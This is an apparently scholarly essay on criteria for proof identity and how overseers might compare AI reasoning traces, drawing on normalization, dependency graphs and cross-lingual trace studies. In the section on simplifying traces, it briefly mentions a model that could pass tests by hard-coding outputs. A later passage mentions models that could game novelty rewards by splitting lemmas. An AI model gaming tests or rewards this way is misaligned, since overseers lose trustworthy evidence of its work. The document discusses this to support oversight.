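For example, to add the numbers from 1 to 100, a model might prove by induction that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 for every n, and then set n = 100. If we remove this detour through the general formula, the induction unrolls into a hundred separate steps, which take the sum from 0 to 1, 3, 6 and so on up to 5050. The simplified proof no longer contains the formula, or the evidence that the model has a method for 200 or 1,000.

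Prawitz replied in 1981 that a proof, as he understood it, is the result of applying certain operations to reach a certain end, not a collection of sentences. Došen agrees, and thinks Feferman was talking about what is provable, not about proofs. Prawitz's reply clarifies his notion of proof, but in it he concedes that normalization can discard sentences that someone wants to know about. If derivations are descriptions, as Tranchini suggests, a reader can still learn different things from two descriptions of the same proof, and an overseer has only the description to read.

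Tranchini also questions whether reductions preserve the procedure. Suppose one function receives y and then x, and returns x. A second function receives the same inputs, builds the pair (x, y), and returns its first member. The second reduces to the first, and they always give the same output, but if a function is a set of instructions, they are different functions. Tranchini describes a stricter version of the criterion that allows reductions only in derivations with no open assumptions. In programming terms, we may run a program on actual inputs, but we may not simplify the code inside a function that has not yet received its inputs.

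Removing detours can also take a great deal of computation. For example, the proof that applies its function twice, here called "twice", gives a proof that applies its function four times when applied to itself. Three copies in a row give 16 and four give 65,536. Five copies give 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, so no computer could write out the normal form. Straßburger cites proofs that fit on a page but would be larger than the universe without their lemmas, and argues that two proofs should count as the same only if their sizes are reasonably close (within a polynomial factor). Scherer (2020), in *Proof theory for programming-language problems*, lists equivalence as undecidable in richer systems, where a single program can work uniformly for every type or types can depend on values. This means no algorithm can settle every case. A short trace that uses each lemma once would be far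 easier to simplify.

Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes uses topology, the study of shape and nearness. Furstenberg defines a set of integers as open if each member belongs to an arithmetic progression (an evenly spaced sequence that runs on forever in both directions) that lies entirely within the set. Every non-empty open set is therefore infinite. If there were only finitely many primes, the integers that none of them divides would form an open set. But the only such integers are 1 and −1, so this non-empty open set would be finite, which is a contradiction.

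Straßburger reports that removing the lemmas from this proof gives Euclid's. The supposedly open set contains 1, so it has to contain a progression through 1. If the primes are p₁, …, pₙ, their product gives the spacing, and the next member after 1 is p₁ × … × pₙ + 1. This is the number Euclid used, and no prime on the list divides it.

Hilbert wanted to reduce one proof to another where possible, and this example does so. But the simplified proof no longer mentions open sets, and Furstenberg's proof was new because it used topology to study primes. Straßburger concludes that lemmas are crucial information and that a criterion of sameness should not eliminate them.

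### Simplifying the traces that an overseer reads

Normal forms help an overseer decide which traces deserve the same reward. Multiplying the step scores penalizes trace 2 for its extra line. An overseer could remove this penalty by simplifying traces 1 and 2 before scoring them. Whether trained reward models already ignore such padding is an empirical question. Simplifying traces could also stop someone from counting a padded copy as a new solution.

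The overseer has to check each trace before simplifying it, because the reductions apply only to valid derivations. Suppose a model adds to trace 1 the false claim that all the pairs have the same product (1 × 100 is 100, but 2 × 99 is 198), and never uses it. A tool that deletes unused lines would remove the claim and leave only trace 1, so a checker given only the simplified version would miss the error.

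Simplification can delete material that matters even if it contains no errors. When E₁(I(a, b)) reduces to a, all of b disappears, whatever it contains. In logic, b is at worst an unneeded valid proof, but in a trace it might be a second calculation that the model used to check its answer. A model fixing a program might also write that it could pass the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and then fix the program properly. A trace reduced to the steps that led to the fix would omit the remark about hard-coding, which an overseer most needs to see. It is therefore safer to compare simplified traces but monitor the originals.

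The method also does little to settle whether pairing, averaging and telescoping (traces 1, 3 and 4) are really different, because they differ in their arithmetic and the standard reductions concern words such as "and" and "if". Došen admits that comparing two proofs of Pythagoras's theorem this way could seem hopeless, but he suspects that the obstacle is the amount of detail rather than the principle. Schroeder-Heister is less optimistic, and says that logic has no precise account of a "proof idea", which is what mathematicians mainly care about when they compare proofs.

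## The view that sameness is the same pattern of dependence

In Trace 1, the line stating that each pair adds up to 101 comes before the line stating that there are 50 pairs. If a model swapped these two lines, hardly anyone would call the result a different argument, because neither line uses the other and the final multiplication uses both. On the dependence view, the two versions are the same because only what each step uses matters. The view takes up the part of Hilbert's note about finding which premises each proof relies on.

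### Linking the letters

Around the time of Prawitz's conjecture, the mathematician Joachim Lambek suggested comparing derivations by their generality. To generalize a derivation, we replace some of its letters with different ones, as far as the same rules allow. Two derivations have the same generality when every generalization of one has a counterpart among the generalizations of the other, with the same assumptions and conclusion. Lambek later found fault with his attempts to make this precise, but Došen describes a simple method. We write down the letters in the assumptions and the conclusion, link those that must match each other however far we generalize, and compare the links.

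The two derivations of p from "p and p" show how this works.

| Rule | Most general form | Link |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | From "p and q", conclude p | The left-hand p to the conclusion |
| E₂ | From "p and q", conclude q | The right-hand p to the conclusion |

The links differ, so these are different proofs. They also count as different under the normal-form view, but the two views differ on lemmas that a proof uses more than once.

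Suppose someone proves "if p then p" once, as a lemma, and uses it twice to get "(if p then p) and (if p then p)". Normalization replaces each use of the lemma with a copy of its proof, so this counts as the same proof as one that proves each half separately. In Došen's version of the example as a program, a function that turns x into the pair (x, x) is given the identity function, which returns whatever it is given. The result is a pair of identity functions. When the halves are proved separately, they can use different letters, so the conclusion generalizes to "(if p then p) and (if q then q)", but when both come from one lemma, all the letters must match.

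Došen concludes that reductions may not always preserve the proof, although Prawitz had thought this direction of the conjecture fairly safe. This could matter to an overseer. If a model calculates a number once and uses it twice, a mistake in the calculation affects both uses, but if it calculates the number twice, the second result can reveal a mistake in the first.

Two proofs can also have the same generality but different normal forms. For example, one proof of "if (if p then p), then (if p then p)" applies the first assumption twice, and another applies it three times. Both link every p to every other p, so they have the same generality, but the matching programs return f(f(x)) and f(f(f(x))). Anyone who accepts the reductions and also counts these programs as the same would have to count all proofs of any given statement as the same. The same would follow from equating "apply it once"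 with "apply it twice".

The criteria do agree for "and" alone, for "or" alone, and for the two together without the distributive law or constants for truth and falsity. In *A New Conjecture about Identity of Proofs*, Pistone (2021) treats them as examples of two broader families, one based on normal forms and one on graphs, and notes that the families are sometimes incompatible. Straßburger says that normalization and generality coincide for intuitionistic propositional logic, but he defines generality through category theory rather than through links between letters.

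Došen considers generality the more promising criterion for classical logic, where the normal-form view makes all proofs of a statement the same. Comparing links is often easier than normalizing, much as filling in a truth table is easier than searching for a derivation. But when he wrote in 2003, nobody had investigated generality beyond propositional logic, and almost all mathematical arguments go beyond it.

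### Proofs without an order

A written derivation has to list its rules in some order, even where the order doesn't matter. Jean-Yves Girard, who invented linear logic, called this "bureaucracy", as Straßburger (2006) reports in *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs*.

Straßburger's later article gives two sequent-calculus derivations of D from four assumptions:

- A
- if A then B
- not A, or C
- if C and B, then D

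Read backwards from the conclusion, one derivation starts with "if C and B, then D" and proves C and B in separate branches. The other starts with "if A then B", goes on to "not A, or C", and ends with "if C and B, then D". But both use A twice, once to get B and once to get C, and then use B and C to get D.

One remedy is to count two derivations as the same if swapping neighbouring rules can turn one into the other. In 2014, Willem Heijltjes and Robin Houston proved that this test can be PSPACE-complete, even in a small part of linear logic. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, so Straßburger considers the swapping test infeasible.

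It is better to record the proof in a form that has no order to begin with. Peter Andrews's matings (1976) keep only the links between matching letters, and the two derivations of D have identical matings. But a mating contains so little information that checking whether it is a correct proof is as hard as proving the formula from scratch.

Girard's proof nets (1987) use the same kind of links for linear logic, where a proof must use each assumption exactly once. This restriction makes it possible to check a proof net in polynomial time. Ordinary logic lets a proof reuse or ignore an assumption, so the links also need a record of what the proof copied or dropped.

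Dominic Hughes's combinatorial proofs (2006) separate these two kinds of information. One part is a graph whose points come in linked pairs, with no copying or dropping. The other is a map from those points to the letters in the formula, which shows what the proof copied or dropped. The combinatorial proof for D has five linked pairs, two for A and one each for B, C and D. Both pairs for A lead back to the single assumption A, which shows that the proof used it twice. A computer can check a combinatorial proof in polynomial time, and every propositional statement that is always true has one.

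Straßburger proposes that two proofs are the same exactly when their combinatorial proofs are identical. This definition treats the two sequent derivations as the same proof, along with a natural deduction derivation and a script for the proof assistant Coq that make the same argument.

### Four requirements

Straßburger sets four requirements for a criterion of sameness, mainly with software verification in mind.

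| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| A computer can check sameness in polynomial time | Formal proofs can be huge |
| Proofs that count as the same differ in size by at most a polynomial factor | A short proof with good lemmas should not count as the same as an astronomically long one without them |
| The criterion works on partial proofs | People often leave gaps for another tool to fill, or leave out routine calculations |
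| The criterion does not depend on notation | Different proof systems write the same argument in different ways |

Normalization fails the size requirement, and the swapping test fails the time requirement. Combinatorial proofs meet all four requirements, but only for classical propositional logic. When the article appeared in 2018, how to handle quantifiers such as "every" and "some" was still an open question.

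The requirements also suit reasoning traces, and the third is especially important because nearly every trace is partial. Trace 1 doesn't show how to multiply 50 by 101, and if the model added the long multiplication, an overseer would not want to count the result as a new argument.

Some logics may have no criterion for sameness that is quick to apply. Pistone points out that a graph system that captures identity completely can become so complex that nobody can check its proofs in polynomial time.

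Logicians are still working this out one logic at a time. *Proof Identity and Categorical Models of BV* (Acclavio, Straßburger and Zamdzhiev, 2026) defines sameness for BV, a logic that adds a connective for sequence to part of linear logic. Researchers use BV to model concurrent programs and causality in quantum computing. It has no sequent calculus or proof nets, and its rules can act deep inside a formula, which allows even more reorderings. The paper therefore uses atomic flows, diagrams that show each letter's path through a derivation as a wire and omit the connectives. Two derivations are the same if removing their lemmas leaves the same flow.

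Acclavio and colleagues prove that removing lemmas changes the flow only by straightening bent wires. The order of straightening doesn't affect the result. The normal-form and dependence views are therefore compatible in BV, although they note that the same correspondence fails in classical logic.

### Dependency graphs of traces

A dependency graph for a trace has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. These are the graphs of traces 1 and 4:

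```
Trace 1

Pair off the numbers ──┬──> Each pair adds up to 101 ──┬──> 50 × 101 = 5050
                       └──> There are 50 pairs ────────┘

Trace 4

k = [k(k+1) − (k−1)k]/2 ──> Add this up to k = 100 ──> All cancels except 5050
```

Swapping the middle lines of trace 1 leaves its graph unchanged. Experiments are needed to find out whether such swaps also leave the scores from trained step-level reward models unchanged. Trace 4 is a single chain, so its steps have only one possible order.

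The shape of a graph is not enough to decide whether two traces are the same. Trace 5 has the same shape as trace 1, although two steps in trace 5 are false. A criterion based on dependence therefore has to compare the content of the steps as well as how they connect. Someone still has to check that each step follows from the steps it uses.

Dependency graphs do help with that check. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) distinguishes errors within a step from accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rest on a false one. If a trace wrongly gives the sum of each pair as 100 and concludes that 50 pairs make 5000, the multiplication is an accumulation error. In trace 5, the multiplication itself is wrong. When language models checked each step against only the steps it used, they identified errors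 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than when they read everything before it.

The same paper defines the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that is sufficient to verify it, but a step can have more than one such set. Trace 2 states the total of the matches twice, and under this definition the final multiplication could depend on either line. If it depends on the earlier line, the restatement is a side branch, and deleting it leaves the graph of trace 1. If it depends on the restatement, the graph has an extra link in the middle.

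### How reliably can a model extract the graph?

The usual method is to divide a trace into steps and ask a language model which earlier steps each one uses. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a small model label every pair of steps with a type of dependence and a strength from 0 to 10. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses one prompt for the whole trace and has the model list only direct dependencies, each with a confidence score. Mukherjee and colleagues compared asking about one pair of steps at a time with asking for all of a step's premises at once, and found that the second worked better overall.

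They also measured how well models from 2024 found the premises. Precision is the share of the listed premises that are right, and recall is the share of the true premises that the model found. The problems in MATH come from competitions and are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 94% | 69% | 90% |
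| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 98% | 70% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 89% | 51% | 82% |

Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, because a missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify, while an extra premise does less harm. Both errors matter when deciding whether two traces are the same, because an extra premise can make identical arguments look different.

Newer models still make many mistakes on longer traces. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues labelled 31 traces by hand, using 8 types of step and 14 types of link. Pairs of annotators working separately agreed closely about the links (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they received the traces already divided into steps. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.65 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It also had to get the type of each link right, so some of its errors may be in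 the labels rather than the connections. On another 30 traces, where the researchers corrected the model's output rather than labelling from scratch, the score was 0.87. That may be too high, because people who edit a draft tend to leave doubtful parts alone.

Small error rates compound quickly when the whole graph has to match. If a model gets each link right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten links of a short trace right about 35% of the time, and all twenty links of two such traces right about 12% of the time. An overseer who compares extracted graphs therefore has to accept near matches, which are not transitive: trace A can nearly match B, and B nearly match C, even if A does not nearly match C.

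Some disagreements may not be errors. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same questions, answers and evidence, and asked each to reconstruct a minimal derivation as a graph. The longest chains in the two graphs had the same length in 65.6% of 6,550 cases. The graphs did not come from traces, so two correct models could have found different routes to the answer.

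Researchers' choices also affect which graphs can match. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, collapse every unbranched run of steps into one point before comparing traces. This makes long traces manageable, but it would reduce trace 4, like any other unbranched argument, to a single point. Only the text attached to that point could then distinguish one such argument from another.

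### Using the graphs to compare traces

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026), by Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, comes close to using the dependence view as a working criterion. The method samples 12 traces per question from four models, extracts their graphs and merges steps that have the same meaning. It also merges the links into a step, but only when the traces reach that step from the same premises. For the sum, this should mostly merge traces 1 and 2, and keep pairing, averaging and telescoping as three separate routes to 5050.

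The method then gives each step a weight. A fact's weight is the share of traces that state it. Any other step's weight is the share of traces that state it, multiplied by the average weight of its premises along the best-supported route. The method selects the answer with the highest weight.

This rewards agreement on the route as well as on the answer, so it can penalize a correct answer that has several good proofs. Suppose seven of twelve traces reach the right answer, three by one route and two by each of two others, while the other five reach a wrong answer by a single route. If each answer rests directly on facts that only its own route states, the right answer gets 7/12 × 3/12 ≈ 0.15 and the wrong one gets 5/12 × 5/12 ≈ 0.17, although a simple majority vote would have chosen the right answer.

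Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for majority voting. It corrected 110 of the majority's wrong answers but replaced 91 right answers with wrong ones. The graphs may therefore be more useful for showing a reader where traces diverge than for choosing between their answers.

### Unused steps and unstated premises

Many steps in a long trace have no path to the answer. Lee and colleagues extracted graphs from 1,260 traces and found that, in models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of erroneous steps never connected to the final answer. Many belonged to attempts the model had abandoned. Scoring a trace by its lowest-scoring step would penalize it for such errors even though its answer doesn't depend on them, so an overseer has good reason to score the connected steps separately. The exact figure is uncertain because any link the extraction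 missed could make an error look unused.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) removed the unconnected steps and had models write their answers again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that the models didn't need those steps to state the answer, but the steps may still have helped them find it. A failed attempt may have led a model to the method that worked, and the connected steps that remained already contained most of the work.

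The links in the text also differ from how the model actually depends on what it has written. Liu and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions for each step changed when it could see all the earlier steps instead of only the premises in the graph. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, about 18% of the total dependence on earlier steps fell outside the graph. Lee and colleagues tried to predict the links in their graphs from how hiding one step affected the model's predictions for another. Their method did little better than guessing that each step depends on the ones just before it.

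A graph of the written steps also omits any premise the model left unwritten. "There are 50 pairs" holds only because the count of numbers is even, so every number has a partner. This premise is not written in Trace 1, so the graph has no point for it. On the sum from 1 to 101, pairing from the outside in leaves 51 without a partner, and a model that repeated the method would need an extra step, whereas telescoping works for any count. The two arguments therefore assume different things, but an overseer who compared only the written steps would not find this difference.

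## The view that sameness is the same main idea

On the main-idea view, two proofs are the same if they share the insight that makes them work, even if the details differ. A mathematician could explain the insight behind trace 1 in a few words: match the numbers from opposite ends. This view is probably closest to what mathematicians mean when they call two solutions the same, but it is hard to turn into a rule.

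Hilbert likened two proofs to two routes in an unpublished note on his 24th problem, which Alama (2014) quotes at length in *Proof identity for mere mortals*. He wanted mathematicians to "investigate the area lying between the two routes" rather than simply choose one or look for a third. Alama tried this with Prover9, an automatic theorem prover that can keep searching after it finds a proof. On a problem about splitting an algebraic structure into two parts, it found 374 proofs before it ran out of inferences. The two shortest differed in only two lines, and Alama judged that they were probably the same proof. A program that counts every new combination of steps as a new proof will therefore report many more proofs than there are distinct ideas.

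In 2007, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog when two proofs are essentially the same. In a later forum thread started by Roberts (2011), David Corfield remarked that people can clearly tell a minor variant from a radically new proof, yet seem to have no tools to formalize the judgement. Corfield favoured a "conceptual" approach that Terence Tao had suggested in reply to Gowers. Another participant, zskoda, objected that Tao's approach compares the sketches mathematicians start from, whereas the hardest part of a finished proof is often in the details. For example, mathematicians had long hoped to build a theory of "motives" in algebraic geometry by imitating an older theory, but this gave nothing sensible until Vladimir Voevodsky found the technical tools that made it work. Voevodsky had the same main idea as the people who failed only if the main idea is the sketch rather than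 the hard step.

Proofs by cases show how this view differs from the normal-form view. In a 2005 post to a logic mailing list, Alessio Guglielmi asked whether anyone really wants to equate a proof by cases with a normal form in which the cases have disappeared. His example, retold here with people in a bar, is that there is always someone such that, if that person is drinking, everyone is. The proof by cases is easy to follow. If everyone is drinking, the statement is true of anyone in the bar. If someone is not drinking, it is true of that person, because the "if" part is false.

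In the proof without cases, we start with any person a and ask whether "if a is drinking, so is b" holds for an arbitrary b. We then try b instead, and ask whether "if b is drinking, so is c" holds for an arbitrary c. The first can fail only if b is not drinking, and the second only if b is, so at least one of them holds. Guglielmi notes that this proof is even shorter. The complaint is that it lacks the idea that a reader can remember from the proof by cases.

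### Disagreement about main ideas

Mathematicians do not always agree on whether two proofs share an idea. *This proof which is not one* gives several proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One is a picture of a square made of nested L-shaped strips, with 1, 3, 5 and so on blocks in them. Another is a proof by induction, which at first looks unrelated to the picture. But we can write its main step as

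(n − 1)² + (n − 1) + (n − 1) + 1 = n²,

and this describes adding two sides and a corner to a smaller square. A third proof replaces the blocks with pairs of coordinates. It copies the picture exactly, but relies on facts about multiplication that themselves need induction. Someone could reasonably group these three proofs in several ways.

The same paper describes disputes with more at stake, such as one over Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In 2006, Xi-Ping Zhu and Huai-Dong Cao challenged the proof and offered a revised version. Some people thought the two proofs were essentially the same, while others thought the original had too many gaps to count as a proof. The paper concludes that mathematicians have no clear, shared criterion for when two proofs are the same, and proposes treating a proof as a network of related presentations with fuzzy edges.

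It also gives an example of one idea leading to opposite conclusions. Hilbert showed that a full hotel with infinitely many rooms can take another guest if everyone moves up one room. In the 14th century, Thomas Bradwardine matched infinitely many souls with infinitely many bodies in much the same way, but concluded that infinite collections cannot exist, because a part would equal the whole. The main-idea view could group these arguments together, although every other criterion discussed so far separates proofs with different conclusions.

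Computer scientists have a similar problem with algorithms. The logician Richard Shore asked for an equivalence relation that would group programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no such relation exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while the usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder. The modern version takes fewer steps and requires the ability to divide, but most mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm.

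Another method starts with one of the numbers as a guess and replaces the guess with a remainder until the guess divides both numbers. Blass and colleagues think this method uses a different idea, but they do not claim that everyone will agree, or even that "the same idea" has a clear meaning.

They attribute much of the disagreement to people's different purposes. Suppose one program's output is another program's input. We could store the whole output, which is fast but takes memory, or recompute each character when the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with plenty of time and memory might call the difference an implementation detail, while someone with a small device would not. People who want to extend an algorithm to new problems care most about its main idea. So does an overseer who wants to know what a model could do with the next problem. The main-idea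 view therefore suits that purpose better than it suits checking individual steps.

### How small edits add up

Even for one person with one purpose, "the same algorithm" may fail to be an equivalence relation, because a long chain of trivial changes can lead to a different algorithm. Blass and colleagues give the example of quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one element, moving smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other, and then sorting each side the same way. A programmer might choose the median of three elements instead of the first element, and few people would call this a new algorithm. Going from three elements to five is also a minor change. But if we continue until we take the median of the entire list, the first step is almost as hard as sorting, and people are much less likely to call the result quicksort.

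A similar chain connects traces 1 and 3. Suppose an overseer counts two four-line traces as the same if at least three of their lines match. We can start with trace 1 and change one line at a time:

| Edit | Line to replace | New text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | Each pair adds up to 101, so its numbers average 50.5. |
| 2 | Fourth | 100 × 50.5 = 5050. |
| 3 | Third | There are 100 numbers. |
| 4 | Second | The average is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. |
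| 5 | First | The numbers are evenly spaced. |

The result is trace 3, with its first sentence split in two. Every version along the way is valid and counts as the same as the one before it. But the first and last versions have no lines in common, so they count as different under the overseer's rule.

We could make the rule transitive by counting any two traces as the same if a chain connects them, but this would merge too many traces. For example, we can add the three steps of trace 4 below trace 1, one at a time, and then delete the lines of trace 1, one at a time. Every version contains a complete argument, and neighbouring versions share at least three quarters of their lines, but the chain connects trace 1, which uses pairing, to trace 4, which uses telescoping. The same method connects any two valid traces with at least three lines each, so all of them would count as the same.

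An overseer who only compares one trace with another can use a rule that is not transitive. Such a rule is a bigger problem for someone who wants to count strategies, as Wu and colleagues did, because the number of groups depends on where they cut the chains. They could measure how far apart two traces are instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A 2008 post on the mathematics blog God Plays Dice doubts that this would work for algorithms either, because somebody has to decide how much each edit counts, and that choice seems subjective.

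### Distances between formal proofs

In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) compared many distances between proofs instead of settling on one. The main experiment used Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof, and Mathlib, its library of theorems. The experiment covered 19 proofs of three theorems: there are infinitely many primes, the square root of 2 is irrational, and the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. For each theorem, Nikolaou chose a base proof and labelled the others as the same argument, the same argument in finer detail, a similar argument or a dissimilar one.

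The 18 measures compare the proofs' text, structure, vocabulary, use of the library and other features. These are the average similarities to the base proof for six of them, where 1 is the most similar:

| What the measure compares | Same | Similar | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Simplified proofs, drawn as trees | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| How well the simplified proofs compress together | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
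| Library theorems that the proofs use directly | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Everything in the library that the proofs depend on | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Lean's own test of identity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing source text works poorly, since the dissimilar proofs came out slightly closer than the similar ones. Lean's test doesn't help, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical. Nikolaou favours two measures. One compares everything that a proof depends on, and the other also compares the links between those results. Both scored 9 out of 10 on a list of desirable properties, such as ignoring the names of variables.

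The results are also some evidence against the normal-form view. None of the three pairs labeled "same" had the same normal form, because Lean's automation had filled in their details differently. But Nikolaou simplified the proofs without replacing library theorems with their proofs, so this is a weaker test than full normalization.

The averages hide a problem with the scores for proofs of the formula for the sum from 1 to n. The base proof uses induction, and Nikolaou labelled the pairing proof as similar to it. The two dissimilar proofs use the hockey-stick identity, a rule for adding entries along a diagonal of Pascal's triangle, and the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. On overall dependence, the favoured measure, pairing scored 0.57, the hockey-stick proof 0.75 and the Bernoulli proof 0.24. Pairing therefore scores higher than the dissimilar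 proofs only if we average their two scores. On theorems used directly, pairing scored 0.05, lower than either dissimilar proof.

The labels could be wrong here, since induction does not obviously have more in common with pairing than with the hockey-stick identity. Nikolaou assigned the labels alone and has prepared a survey for mathematicians but not yet run it, so the experiment so far shows only which measures agree with one person's judgement.

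Proofs that cite a known result are also hard to compare. One proof about primes relies on Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument. It scored 0.66 against a proof that spells the argument out, while Christian Goldbach's proof, which uses a different construction, scored 0.88. Comparing axioms did not help either. Shipman (2020), in *PhD position in proof theory at the University of Bath*, suggests telling proofs apart with reverse mathematics, which studies the axioms that theorems need. But all 19 of Nikolaou's proofs depend on the same three axioms, because Mathlib's routine tools use them everywhere. A finer analysis might still find differences.

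In a smaller test outside Lean, Euclid's proof and the topological proof were far apart in their concepts but produced the same new prime from every list tried. Nikolaou therefore recommends reporting several distances. Relying on one could also cause problems in training, because a model rewarded for proofs that are new by that measure may learn to split lemmas or add detours instead of finding new ideas.

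None of the measures reliably detected the same idea in proofs of different theorems. When measured by overall dependence, proofs of the same theorem had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for proofs of different theorems. The closest pairs from different theorems were similar in style, such as in often citing advanced results. This is a serious gap for the main-idea view, because we usually expect an idea to be useful for more than one problem. Nikolaou proposes looking for the largest template that fits both proofs, but has not tested this.

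Recent work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis could provide a harder test. The hypothesis is that any method for 3-SAT, a basic problem about whether a logical formula can be true, needs exponential time. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, with a proof checked in Lean. Nikolaou suggests comparing independent refutations by checking whether they contain the same algorithm, but does not do so. The algorithm is a sensible candidate for the main idea, since refuting the hypothesis amounts to showing that a faster one exists. But anyone who tried this would have to decide when two algorithms are the same, and would again face the objections of Blass and colleagues.

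### The same answer in seven languages

Ordinary reasoning traces have no formal library, so comparing them requires other methods. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, gave six models the same questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover academic multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge, and scientific calculations. The main analysis compares two traces only if both reached the right answer.

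The researchers gave each pair of traces three scores:

- **Shared content**, from 0 to 1. A program matches each step with the closest step in the other trace, in both directions, and averages how close the matches are. It adjusts for the fact that sentences in some pairs of languages look more alike to the software than others.
- **Order**, from −1 to 1, which measures whether matching steps appear in the same order.
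- **Overall resemblance**, which turns each whole response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compares the two lists.

To check the scores, they translated a five-step trace and then reversed the steps. The scores for shared content and overall resemblance stayed high, at 0.86 and 0.83, but the order score was −0.96.

In the main experiment, average scores across models and benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 for overall resemblance, from 0.50 to 0.63 for shared content, and from 0.31 to 0.47 for order. These scores are on different scales, so the researchers put more weight on rankings. Of the quarter of pairs with the highest overall resemblance, 52.1% to 67.3% were not in the top quarter for shared content. We would expect 75% if the two scores were unrelated and 0% if they ranked the pairs identically, so two responses that look alike as a whole may have quite different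 steps.

Traces with different steps can still share a main idea. In one science problem, a gas at constant temperature shrinks from 6.85 to 4.65 cubic decimetres, and the task is to find its original pressure. The Hindi and Russian traces both work out the original volume, apply Boyle's law (pressure times volume stays the same) and convert the units. But the Russian trace has separate steps for listing the data and rounding the answer, and the pair scored only 0.27 for shared content. Most people would say the two solutions have the same main idea.

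Sun and colleagues also asked bilingual volunteers to compare traces from Claude Opus 4.6, using 60 English–Chinese pairs and 60 English–Spanish pairs. There were three labels:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Same | The key claims and the logical path match, whatever the wording |
| Partially different | The path is recognizably the same, but a step or part of the argument differs |
| Substantially different | The strategy, breakdown, premises or order of the core steps differ |

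At least two people labelled each pair without seeing the scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.41 for English–Chinese and 0.58 for English–Spanish, which is moderate for people with written definitions. The labels correlated with shared content (0.37 and 0.44) and order (0.42 and 0.38), but had almost no correlation with overall resemblance.

These labels cover more than main ideas. Two traces count as "substantially different" if their core steps come in a different order, even where the dependence view would ignore the order. Annotators mostly reported missing steps and differences in level of detail and order. The study is therefore better evidence that the content score detects differences people notice than that it detects different ideas.

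GPT-5.6, a language model, did worse at the same task. It received the annotators' instructions and the English–Chinese pairs, and never chose "substantially different". In one case, the first trace ruled out every wrong option and the second went straight to the right one. The annotators unanimously called these substantially different, but GPT-5.6 called them the same. Its labels correlated with the human labels at 0.24, compared with 0.42 for the content score on the same pairs, although the sample is too small to be confident about the gap. An overseer who uses a language model to count strategies may undercount them.

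Some of the variation could have nothing to do with language, so the researchers ran a control with two of the models, comparing the traces for two English wordings of each question. For 272 of 337 questions, the two English traces shared more content with each other than the English trace shared with those in other languages, and the average difference was 0.09. But even within English, 41% to 60% of the pairs with the highest overall resemblance were not in the top quarter for shared content. Changing the language makes traces diverge more, but it does not explain why the two scores disagree. The control did not repeat any question with identical wording, so it cannot show how much a model's traces vary between attempts.

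### Do pairing and averaging share an idea?

Trace 3 uses the fact that the average of evenly spaced numbers is halfway between the first and the last. This is true because numbers at equal distances from the two ends always have the same sum, which trace 1 spells out. So trace 3 relies on a known result whose natural proof is pairing, much like the proof about primes that cites Euclid's argument.

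We can also test the two methods on other sums, since people who want to extend a method care most about its idea. Both work for 3, 7, 11 and 15, where the pairs add up to 18 and the average is 9. Both fail for the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, and for the same reason. The outer pair adds up to 17 and the inner pair to 13, so the average is not halfway between 1 and 16. Telescoping still works for squares if we use a different identity:

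k² = [k(k + 1)(2k + 1) − (k − 1)k(2k − 1)]/6.

The methods do differ on the sum from 1 to 101, where averaging still works but pairing leaves 51 without a match. We can fix this with a small change, by writing the list backwards below itself so that each of the 101 columns adds up to 102, and then halving the total. This works for any number of terms, and Nikolaou's pairing proof takes this form.

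Traces 1 and 3 therefore seem to share a main idea, that the numbers balance around the middle, while trace 4 seems to have a different one. An overseer could count pairing and averaging as one approach when checking whether a model has found several, but should treat them as different when predicting mistakes on lists of odd length.

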